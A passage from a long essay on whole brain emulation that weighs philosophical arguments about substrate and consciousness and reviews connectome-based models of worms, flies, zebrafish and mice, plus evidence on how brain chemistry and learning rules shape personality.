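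If Block interprets the experiment correctly, which other researchers dispute, it is a problem for some functionalist theories. It gives much less support to the view that consciousness depends on biology. A functionalist could say that people are conscious of the unreported letters because of the letters' role in a brief visual memory, which a computer could also have.

A more general objection to Block is that if living tissue contributes something that doesn't affect any signal, this contribution can't be what makes people talk about their experiences. Block can answer that in people the electrochemical process is the experience and also causes the talk, while in a computer a different process causes the same talk. This answer is consistent, but he still has to explain why one process is felt and the other isn't. Schwitzgebel surveys biological naturalism in *Do Computers Have the Wrong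 "Substrate" for Consciousness?* and finds neither of the view's two main forms entirely compelling.

### Why the emulation's word would not settle it

If an accurate emulation complains of a headache, the complaint is weak evidence that it feels pain, because Searle, Tononi and Block expect the complaint just as much as a functionalist does. Chalmers's report after the replacement operation has the same weakness.

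Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the problem exact:

odds after the complaint = odds before × P(complaint if conscious) / P(complaint if not conscious)

If the model is accurate, the emulation is as likely to say it is conscious if it isn't as if it is, so its saying so doesn't change the odds that it is. Longer conversations don't help, because the emulation would also keep its source's opinions about consciousness.

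An emulation is an especially poor subject for this kind of test because it is built to copy a person who already talks about her experience. A machine that described something like consciousness without ever having been exposed to human talk of it would be more informative.

Pelczar argues that a system has the same mental life as a brain if it has the same input-output organisation, whatever happens in between. That organisation is defined at the neurons that receive signals from the body and send signals to it. On this view, an emulation that matched its source at those points would have the same mental life. But tests could show only that the two match, so Pelczar would still need an argument that matching is enough.

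### The energy argument

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that defenders of substrate independence ignore energy. A Turing machine uses none, but real brains and computers do, and how much they use depends on what they are made of. Since processing information takes energy, he concludes that information processing depends on the material too. He admits this isn't a strict proof and claims only that substrate independence fails in important real cases.

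The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Thagard cites an estimate that a neural network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, 25 million times as much. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that power would cost $50,000 an hour. IBM's neuromorphic TrueNorth chip models a million neurons on 70 milliwatts. Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 86,000 of these chips, which would use about six kilowatts and cost 60 cents an hour to power, although TrueNorth's neurons are much simpler than real ones.

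These figures support Thagard's claim that hardware matters, but they also show that a cost that looks prohibitive on one machine may be trivial on another. High costs limit how many emulations people could run, but they don't make an emulation less like its source.

Thagard adds that speed is part of a mind's function, since an animal that recognises predators too slowly gets eaten. A brain made of toilet paper would be useless partly because it would be too slow. Slowness is a serious problem for a machine in the ordinary world, but much less serious for an emulation in virtual surroundings, because the surroundings can run equally slowly.

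Thagard also has doubts about gradually replacing neurons with chips, which would need space, power and precise timing inside a living skull. He compares this with artificial hearts, which still served only as temporary replacements decades after surgeons first implanted a Jarvik heart in a person in 1982. But an emulation doesn't have to fit inside a skull or work alongside living cells, so the comparison doesn't count against scanning a brain and running the model elsewhere.

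Energy may matter more because of how it shaped the brain's design. *Is the mind a program?*, a 2024 forum post, points out that keeping software separate from hardware takes extra energy. Engineers accept this because it lets them run many programs on one machine. The brain evolved without that need, and its new mechanisms were built from whatever the body already used. It may therefore have no level at which its computation is independent of its chemistry. If so, scale separation is less likely, and a model that omits the chemistry could get the source's behaviour wrong. This is a reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't show that the chemistry can't be modelled.

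### What only a neuron could do

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, considers what a chip would need to reproduce to have the same inputs and outputs as a neuron. Besides spiking, neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and affects nearby cells without a synapse. They also exchange signals with astrocytes, star-shaped cells that regulate synapses and, in fruit flies, directly control some behaviour. Part of a neuron can release transmitter locally even when the whole cell doesn't fire. Every neuron also changes with use, so the chip would have to change in the same way or its later responses would be wrong.

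Some of these signals are tied to the cell's energy supply. Cells store energy for immediate use in a molecule called ATP, and brain cells also release ATP as a signal. One of its breakdown products, adenosine, builds up during waking hours and makes people sleepy. Coffee keeps people awake by blocking adenosine's effects. A chip that ran on electricity would produce no adenosine unless engineers added a way to make it, and each such addition would make the chip more like a cell.

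Cao remains a functionalist, because her point is that the more functions a part has to perform, the fewer things can perform them all. She is less sceptical about narrow abilities, such as recognising objects, where artificial networks have already succeeded.

Cao's argument is strong against replacing neurons one at a time, because the remaining living cells need real nitric oxide and adenosine. But in a model of the whole brain, numbers can stand in for these chemicals. She replies that the calculation might require more computing than is possible. Simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount.

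How much this matters depends on whether a model has to follow individual molecules. A human brain takes up about 1.2 litres. If tracking the concentration of nitric oxide in cubes ten micrometres wide were enough, the model would need about 1.2 trillion numbers, roughly 1% as many as it would need to store one for each of 100 trillion synapses. Following every protein would be hopeless. Cao has given good reasons to doubt that a model of spikes alone would be enough, but not to think that a model would have to follow individual molecules. Laboratory work on neurons will have to settle whether it would.

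Mandelbaum draws a similar conclusion about the connectome. Hormones and neuromodulators can change how a person feels and acts without changing which neurons connect to which, so a wiring map can't be enough. He thinks this means that either consciousness requires biology or the functions that matter lie below the level of the neuron. In the second case, emulation remains possible in principle but loses its main attraction, which was that people could copy a brain without collecting or understanding most of its detail.

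In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, Hanson replies that two of Mandelbaum's three main claims are true but long known, and that the third is false. Sandberg and Bostrom had already allowed for neuromodulators in 2008, so Mandelbaum's point about wiring is an objection to a more modest proposal than theirs. His warning about cost does apply to their proposal.

Mandelbaum's more unusual claim is that an emulation without feelings might have no desires, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Many philosophers think beliefs exist partly through their connection with desires, so the emulation might have no beliefs either. Emulations would then be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to put to work.

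This could happen to a model built only from a wiring map, if it left out the chemistry that makes people want things. Its makers would notice, because it wouldn't do anything. But the argument fails against a model accurate enough to behave as its source would. If the source got up at six to finish a report for an employer, so would the emulation, though Mandelbaum could still deny that it felt any real desire to.

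## How far wiring alone predicts behaviour: worm, fly, fish and mouse

Hanson argues that a good enough copy of a brain's structure would keep its owner's dispositions. Cao and Mandelbaum reply that a wiring map leaves out much of what neurons do. Biologists have complete wiring maps for a few small animals, so modellers can test these claims by simulating a brain from such a map and comparing its predictions with living animals of the same species.

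The neuroscientist Jakob Macke, who helped build a model of the fruit fly's visual system, told Michigan Public (2024) that a wiring map shows how information could flow between neurons, but not which route it takes. To work out the route, modellers need quantities the map leaves out, such as the strength of each synapse. They can measure these, borrow them from other animals, guess them, or adjust them until the model behaves as it should. Adjusting them weakens the test of whether wiring predicts behaviour, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can match an animal's behaviour even if its wiring is wrong. The best evidence therefore comes from models with very few adjustable numbers.

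### The worm

The 1986 map of *C. elegans* was a composite of five worms. It listed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. Biologists have since mapped about ten individual worms, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Yet nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the worm, which has only about 300 neurons.

One reason is that the map supplies few of the numbers a model needs. To measure a worm neuron's electrical properties directly, researchers have to cut through the animal's outer layer, hold it still and record from one or a few cells at a time, and they still haven't done this for most of the nervous system. Most worm neurons also send graded signals instead of spikes. Graded signals rise and fall continuously with the cell's voltage, so a model has to get the size of every signal right.

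Much of the worm's signalling also bypasses its synapses. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can affect cells that the releasing neuron doesn't touch. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often spread in ways the wiring map would not predict, because of this non-synaptic signalling. No model of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

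OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, tried to model the whole worm. *OpenWorm*, an overview of the project, describes how its members combined a model of the nervous system with a model of a body moving through fluid or gel. They had to estimate many properties of the worm's ion channels from those of other species. Signals in the model ran from the neurons to the body but not back. The simulated worm could crawl, but it could not follow a smell, seek a comfortable temperature or learn.

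BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates the feedback between a worm's neurons, body and surroundings. The virtual worm senses a chemical, its neurons respond, its 96 muscles contract, and the movement changes what it senses next. It travels towards the chemical in a zigzag, much as a real worm does. The model covers 136 neurons, each divided into sections less than two micrometres long, and includes 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five model neurons against recordings from real cells and set the properties of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions.

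However, Zhao and colleagues fitted the properties of the synapses instead of reading them off the map. A computer adjusted them until the correlations between the model neurons' activity roughly matched those in real worms. The remaining mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Removing the synapses or gap junctions from the model disrupted forward movement, so the movement does depend on having connections. But because the team fitted the synapses to recordings, BAAIWorm shows that the worm's wiring is compatible with zigzag crawling, not that anyone could have predicted the crawling from the wiring. The model also includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, while Zanichelli and colleagues require 90% for a whole brain.

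In 2024, Simeon and colleagues ignored the wiring and instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Extending them to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if accuracy kept improving with more data at the same rate, and the networks would still be simulations rather than emulations.

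### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The strongest evidence that wiring predicts behaviour comes from a very simple model of the fruit fly. It uses a standard type of model neuron called leaky integrate-and-fire. Input raises the neuron's voltage, which gradually leaks away. If input arrives quickly enough to push the voltage to a threshold, the neuron spikes and its voltage resets.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied the same two equations to each of 127,400 neurons in FlyWire, a wiring map of one female fly's brain:

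dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is receiving. The first equation moves the voltage towards V₀ + g, and the second makes the input fade within a few milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. Shortly after a spike, the input g of every neuron it connects to changes by

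w = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 mV

The sign is plus if the neuron that fired excites others and minus if it inhibits them. Under these rules, one spike arriving through ten synapses raises the next neuron's voltage by at most 0.43 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a resting neuron fires only if about 160 synapses excite it at the same moment.

Real neurons differ in shape, excitability and chemistry, but the model gives them all the same properties. Shiu and colleagues took the time constants and voltages from earlier work on flies and adjusted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the mouthpart a fly extends to feed.

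The team then tested how much this result depended on the wiring. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every run with the real map, but in only one of 100 runs after they randomly shuffled the connection strengths.

They also tested the model against living flies, using 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding area. The model predicted whether activating each type would make MN9 fire. The researchers then used light to activate the same types in genetically modified flies and checked whether the proboscis lifted. It lifted for ten of the 11 types predicted to make MN9 fire, and for four of the 95 types predicted not to.

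This screen is probably the source of a claim made in March 2026 by Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, that the model predicted motor behaviour "at 95% accuracy". He made it in an announcement that Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. The figure does not appear in the paper by Shiu and colleagues, but 101 correct predictions out of 106 is 95%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because only 14 of the types lifted the proboscis, so always answering "no" would have been right 92 times, or 87%. It is more impressive that the model found ten of those 14 with only one false alarm.

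The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could check. Excluding the screen, in which most of the correct answers were "no", it was right on 84%. Changing the strength of all synapses by 30% in either direction reduced the overall accuracy only to between 85% and 88%, so the results don't depend on a precise value for this strength, the model's one adjustable number.

Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought that the Ir94e taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that activating them would suppress feeding. It also predicted that activating these neurons would not stop a fly from responding to a strong sugar solution, whereas activating bitter-sensing neurons would. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

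The model was also tested on two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in a fly's antennae, both of which trigger grooming. It correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate a particular grooming neuron, as recordings from living flies showed. From synapse counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate it, since the first has 103 synapses onto that neuron and the second has 78. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, which cancels the effect. This mechanism has not yet been tested in real flies.

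The model's mistakes show what wiring leaves out. It got a cell type called Phantom wrong, probably because Phantom works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting one that is already silent has no effect. The model also got a cell type called Usnea wrong. Flies fed less when researchers silenced the Usnea neurons, and also when they blocked a gene needed to process neuropeptides in those neurons alone. Usnea therefore seems to rely on neuropeptides, which the model does not include.

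Shiu and colleagues also did not use wiring alone. To decide whether each connection excites or inhibits, they relied on software that predicts a neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images. About 24% of fly neurons appear to use glutamate, which can excite or inhibit in flies, and the team assumed that it inhibits. When they assumed that it excites, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the rate of false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. A mistake about one transmitter can therefore change the predicted behaviour even if every connection is correct.

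A crude model works for a fly while detailed ones struggle with a much smaller worm, partly because the fly model was given an easier test. It had to predict whether certain neurons would respond, mostly in two well-studied reflexes with known inputs and outputs. Shiu and colleagues warn that its firing rates are unlikely to be accurate and that it probably works badly for circuits with a lot of background inhibition or chemical modulation. Randi and colleagues gave the worm's wiring map a much harder test by comparing it with how signals spread between thousands of pairs of neurons.

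Macke's team estimated the missing numbers another way, by training a model to do a task. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used a wiring map of part of the fly's visual system to model about 45,000 of its neurons, and trained the model to detect motion in clips from an animated film. They never trained it on recordings of neurons, but its neurons came to respond much as the real ones do. For instance, the cells that detect movement in a particular direction in a fly also did so in the model. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* cites this result as a sign that structure reveals something about function, although neuroscientists still disagree about how much.

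The method works when researchers know what a circuit is for. They could train the visual model because they knew it had to detect motion, but nobody could name a training task that would recover a particular person's grudge.

### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly whose brain model appeared to control its body. According to Futurism, Wissner-Gross claimed that no earlier whole-brain emulation had completed the loop from sensing to acting. The company's more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and acknowledges that the work builds on existing maps and models.

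The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had published code for its brain model, which was based on the work of Shiu and colleagues, but not for the link between brain and body, which was the new part. According to *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, one blogger was annoyed enough to spend about three days rebuilding part of the system from the company's description.

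The link matters because the FlyWire map covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons that control the legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain model could have controlled a body without a nerve cord. Whatever turned the model's output into leg movements cannot have been wiring copied from that brain. The critique also asked for evidence of known brain activity in the model, such as the moving patch of active neurons that serves as a fly's compass.

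In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that a video of lifelike movement establishes little. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body, feeding a random mixture of signals from 148 sensors in the body to the worm's sensory neurons. An artificial neural network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands that made the fly's six legs move like those of real flies. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

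All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain without loss. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that Brunton posted the work in response to Eon's announcement. Brunton's work doesn't show that Eon's fly worked the same way, and The Decoder describes the company as avoiding that kind of training. But it does mean that a convincing walk isn't enough evidence of a working fly brain. The shuffling test that Shiu and colleagues used would help, because if a simulated fly walks just as well with its wiring scrambled, the wiring isn't what makes it walk.

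A better map for such models appeared on 3 September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a complete wiring diagram of a male fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. The diagram includes the nerve cord, so a modeller can follow connections from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs.

Within days, people were using the map to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes one project in which images from Doom stimulate the model's sensory neurons, and the model's activity operates the controls. In another, the model plays Super Mario 64, where Mario jumps around and repeatedly walks into walls.

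The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most do not complete the loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the fly model that plays Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time with music, said that it was overtrained on a single track, couldn't play others and made little use of its visual input. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in other projects that trained a flexible network on top of the fly's wiring, much as Brunton and colleagues did, or retrained the wiring itself with the standard algorithm for neural networks.

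He considers a complete loop through an unaltered connectome an unsolved research problem. Part of the difficulty is working out which muscle each motor neuron moves and what each sensory neuron detects, which biologists have done for only some of the thousands of neurons involved. Using a game controller makes this harder because no fly neuron corresponds to a button press.

### Fish and mice: structure and activity from one animal

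In the fly studies, the wiring came from one animal and the measurements from others. Recording a brain's activity and then mapping the same brain would test the link between structure and function more directly. Researchers have begun to do this with young zebrafish, which have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so a microscope can be used to record activity across most of the brain.

One such dataset, ZAPBench, contains two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish. The fish's head was fixed while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other visual stimuli. Researchers have trained networks to predict the activity a few moments ahead from past activity alone, but the predictions are less accurate further ahead. Training on data from two other fish didn't improve the predictions, though one failed attempt is weak evidence that fish brains are too different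 for this to work.

With a wiring map of the same fish, researchers could give one network both the wiring and the past activity, give another only the activity, and compare their predictions. The difference would directly measure how much the wiring improves the predictions. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released a preliminary dataset with both structure and activity from one young zebrafish, but checking the map by hand is slow.

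Models based on parts of the fish brain have made some correct predictions. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in a part of the brainstem that helps a fish hold its eyes still after moving them. They built a very simple model from the connections, using some information from earlier studies of the same cells. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

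The largest project of this kind in a mammal is MICrONS. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex during 14 sessions over six days, and then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The map, published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses and covers about 0.2% of the brain. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons by hand. Many signals reaching the mapped neurons come from outside the block, so no model of the block could run on its wiring alone.

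According to The Decoder, Eon Systems plans to emulate a whole mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. But even on an optimistic estimate, a complete map of the mouse brain would take five years, and the model would still need to be built and tested.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | Whole nervous system | About half |
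| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 in the brain | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | About 80%, roughly once a second |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Single cells only in about the top third of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Up to a million, or just over 1%, twice a second |

Zanichelli and colleagues, who compiled most of these figures, conclude that no method has yet recorded a whole brain in any organism in enough detail to show every spike of every neuron. They count a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90% of the neurons at once. The usual method, calcium imaging, makes active neurons glow, but the glow changes too slowly to show individual spikes in many cells. A newer method that tracks voltage directly has reached 200 images a second in zebrafish, but for only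 about a third of the brain, and its developers have presented data from only one fish.

Since different models can fit the same recordings, researchers also have to stimulate or silence neurons and see what changes. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion pairs, counting each direction separately, which is far too many to test. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) propose testing only the two million or so pairs joined by a synapse, about 0.01% of the total. This would work if neurons without a synapse between them rarely affect each other directly, but in the worm experiments they sometimes did.

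### From a typical fly to a particular one

Shiu and colleagues built their model from an existing map of one fly's brain and tested its predictions on other flies. This was possible only because brain wiring is much the same from one fly to the next. The model's success is therefore evidence about what flies have in common. A model built from a different fly's map would probably have predicted feeding just as well, so the result doesn't show whether the model preserved anything peculiar to the fly that was mapped.

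Such models are at best attempts at the roadmap's species-generic level of emulation, and they fall well short of it because it requires the full range of a species' behaviour. They support the idea that an emulation could inherit the reflexes and drives that all members of a species share, but offer much less support for Hanson's view that it would inherit one person's habits and opinions.

Animals have individual traits that a model could try to reproduce. Genetically identical flies differ in how often they turn left or right and how strongly they prefer light, and these differences last for days. Genetically identical mice kept in standard conditions differ consistently in anxiety, curiosity and sociability. Worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections, but nobody knows how much of this variation affects their behaviour.

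A researcher could measure which way each of ten flies prefers to turn, map their brains, and ask someone who hasn't seen the measurements to predict each fly's preference from a model of its brain. Guessing would get all ten right only about once in a thousand attempts. The obstacle is the labour of checking the maps by hand, which took 33 person-years for FlyWire and would take 330 for ten maps at that rate. Better software is quickly reducing this labour, and biologists can already begin to compare individuals using the complete maps of male and female flies.

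Learned behaviour is a harder test, and none of these models was built to reproduce anything a particular animal had learned. Suppose researchers trained a fly to avoid a harmless smell, mapped its brain and built a model like that of Shiu and colleagues. The model gives every synapse the same strength, so it could show the learned response only if training had changed the number of synapses between some neurons. If training had only strengthened existing synapses, the model would lose the memory. So if the model didn't avoid the smell, the memory might still have been in the brain's structure but left out by the scan or the model. If it did avoid the smell, researchers would still need to check that a model of an untrained fly didn't.

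Success with flies would also be weaker evidence about people than it might seem. Mineault notes that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does, whereas more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. A modeller who gets one connection slightly wrong in a fly can often find the usual pattern in other flies. But if a person's memory of her sister depends on connections that nobody else has, the modeller can't use other brains to correct a mistake in them.

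## Which traits depend on chemistry, learning rules and the body

Even if a scan recorded every connection in a person's brain correctly, the emulation could still have a different character. The model also needs rules for how neurons respond and how synapses change with experience, the right levels of many chemicals, and signals like those the body sends to the brain. Current models include little of this. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most leave out neuromodulators, and that researchers have sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds in the brain.

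### From milliseconds to weeks

Neuroscientists best understand fast signalling, a neuron's response to its inputs over a few milliseconds. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how a neuron spikes in 1952, and researchers have since tested similar equations against recordings from many types of neuron.

Synapses also change in strength from moment to moment. A synapse that has just released some of its transmitter has less to release at the next spike. If each spike released half of what was left, three spikes in quick succession would release 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the store, which would then refill within seconds. Other synapses become temporarily stronger with repeated use. Simple equations describe both effects, known as short-term plasticity, but their parameters differ between types of synapse.

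Long-term plasticity takes minutes to hours, and its effects can last much longer. In laboratory experiments, a synapse often strengthens if the sending neuron repeatedly fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. Neuromodulators affect the result too. A simple rule that includes dopamine is

Δw = η × D × e

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, η is the learning rate, and D is how far dopamine is above or below its usual level. The last term, e, is a quickly fading trace of recent activity at the synapse. In 2014 Sho Yagishita and colleagues found such a time limit in slices of mouse brain, where dopamine strengthened connections only if it arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the signal.

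A small mistake in such a rule could change what an emulation learns. If the trace halves every half second in the source, an action taken two seconds before a reward gets 1/16 of the full credit. If the modeller makes it halve every second, the same action gets 1/4. The emulation would then learn four times as strongly as its source from such near-coincidences, and it might become superstitious even though the scan recorded every connection correctly.

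Over days to weeks, synapses also appear and disappear, which changes the wiring itself and is the process biologists understand least. A 2026 LessWrong memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, explains that the microscopes that show every synapse work only on dead tissue, so nobody can image the same piece of brain before and after it learns something. Researchers have fitted learning rules to the effects of artificial stimulation, but don't know whether these rules hold for natural activity. The rules also leave out hormones, stress and gene activity, all of which affect learning.

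The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them under many conditions, and then preserving them to see what changed. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough, but the memo estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

### A model with fixed synapses

Most brain models keep every synapse at a fixed strength. According to the memo, an emulation built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It could draw on anything its source had learned, and ongoing activity could hold the last few sentences of a conversation. But it could not learn, so once that activity changed, it would have no record of the conversation.

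Some people come close to this condition. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Molaison could still converse and hold a number in mind by repeating it, but he formed almost no lasting memories of events in the remaining 55 years of his life. He did get better at drawing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though each day he had forgotten practicing the day before. A model with fixed synapses couldn't learn even that skill. Molaison's case shows that a person can seem much the same from one conversation to the next without remembering any of them, so a good conversation with an emulation would be a poor test of its learning rules.

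### Serotonin and personality

The memo compares an emulation with faulty chemistry to a person on Paxil, and extends the comparison to faulty update rules. It argues that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably still be coherent and recognisable, but with altered learning, emotions and personality. It also allows for a worse outcome, in which the errors push the emulation into states that no living brain could reach. Its evidence comes from the effects of antidepressants, sedatives, sleep loss and the COMT gene.

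There is fairly good evidence that antidepressants change personality in people with depression. *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009) describes a trial in which 120 patients took paroxetine (Paxil), 60 took a placebo and 60 had cognitive therapy. The placebo group's depression improved by 1.2 standard deviations, but neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low, fell by only 0.18. Compared with placebo patients whose depression had improved equally, those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* likewise finds that the drug's effect on neuroticism remains after allowing for changes in patients' psychological symptoms.

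In healthy people the effect is smaller or absent. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012) gave a similar drug or a placebo to 80 healthy people who had a parent or sibling with a history of depression. After four weeks, neuroticism had fallen by 3 points in the drug group and risen by 1 point in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores had a standard deviation of 21 at the start, so the trial could have missed a true fall of up to about 0.4 standard deviations. A fall of that size would move an average person to about the 34th percentile, a change that a spouse might notice but that wouldn't make them seem like a different person.

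Two smaller trials that Knorr and colleagues summarise did find changes in healthy volunteers. In one, with 51 people, four weeks of paroxetine reduced negative feelings and made people more sociable. In the other, with 20 people, two weeks of citalopram made them more self-directed.

A brief chemical change may also have lasting effects. *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* reports lower neuroticism and higher extraversion and openness in depressed patients three months after treatment with psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. The body clears the drug within about a day, so any lasting effect must come from something else, such as altered synapses. Weiss, Ginige and colleagues (2023), in *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, also found lower neuroticism after psilocybin. But neither trial had a placebo-only group,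 so the therapy sessions or the patients' recovery may have caused the changes. If the drug itself caused them, an emulation that ran for a few hours with the wrong serotonin settings might stay changed after engineers corrected the settings.

### Dopamine and self-control

Drugs that act on dopamine can have more dramatic effects. Parkinson's disease kills neurons that produce dopamine, and doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which activate the same receptors. Some patients then develop an impulse control disorder and gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* describes the largest study, based on interviews with 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada. Such disorders affected 17.1% of those taking an agonist and 6.9% of the rest. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse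 Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar difference among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4% against 6.9%.

These figures count only people who had symptoms at the time, and more develop them later. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought* reports that about 45% of a group of 411 patients, most of whom took agonists, developed symptoms over five years. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017) found that the problem stayed common even after patients had cut their dose by more than half. Among those who stopped taking the drug, it was no longer significantly more common than among people who had never taken it. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, was not linked to the problem. This suggests that a model has to get the receptors right as well as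 the amount of dopamine.

None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, so patients who received agonists may have differed from the others beforehand. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* compares 613 Spanish patients with 179 people without the disease. It finds that patients with impulse control disorders more often had an impulsive personality or similar problems before they became ill. It also finds that higher doses carry more risk, which is consistent with the drugs being part of the cause. A chemical error might therefore have little effect on the emulation of a cautious person but ruin the emulation of someone who had always only just managed to control her impulses.

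### Sleep, genes and hormones

According to the memo, sleep loss "profoundly impairs" the brain's ability to consolidate memories. In 2021 Chloe Newbury and colleagues pooled the human experiments and found a more modest effect. People who stayed awake after learning something later remembered it worse by about 0.28 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rested person would remember more than a sleepless one 58% of the time. Staying awake before learning did more harm, about 0.62 standard deviations. Most of these experiments covered a single night, so they are weak evidence about an emulation whose modelled sleep never worked properly.

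Benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives, are clearer evidence. A patient who takes one before a medical procedure can often answer questions sensibly during it but remember almost nothing of it the next day, although older memories remain.

The COMT gene is poor evidence for the memo's argument. It encodes an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. Two common versions of the enzyme differ by one amino acid, and in brain tissue one is roughly a third less active than the other. In 2001 Michael Egan and colleagues gave a card-sorting test, in which the rule keeps changing, to patients with schizophrenia, their siblings and unrelated volunteers. The version people carried explained about 4% of the variation in how often they stuck to an old rule. But when Jennifer Barnett, Louise Scoriels and Marcus Munafò pooled later studies in 2008, they found little if any link with card sorting, memory or verbal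 fluency. The only significant result was a difference of about one IQ point, and they suspected that journals had favoured positive findings. If a difference that large in enzyme activity has almost no visible effect, people can tolerate a sizeable error in at least this part of their chemistry.

Hormones can change a single motive without changing most of a person's character. In trials that Peter Snyder and colleagues published in 2016, 790 men aged 65 or over with low testosterone used a testosterone gel or a placebo for a year. The hormone increased sexual desire and slightly improved mood but did not significantly reduce fatigue. Engineers emulating one of these men would need his testosterone level as well as his wiring. They could get the level from a blood test before the scan.

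### Damage to particular regions

People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. According to the memo, this implies that fast signalling is robust and that the update rules are fragile. But the neurons that survive an injury still signal normally, so these cases show that a brain can tolerate losing some of its cells, not that it can tolerate a small signalling error in all of them. General anaesthetics, by contrast, change how ion channels and receptors work throughout the brain, and they can make someone unconscious in under a minute.

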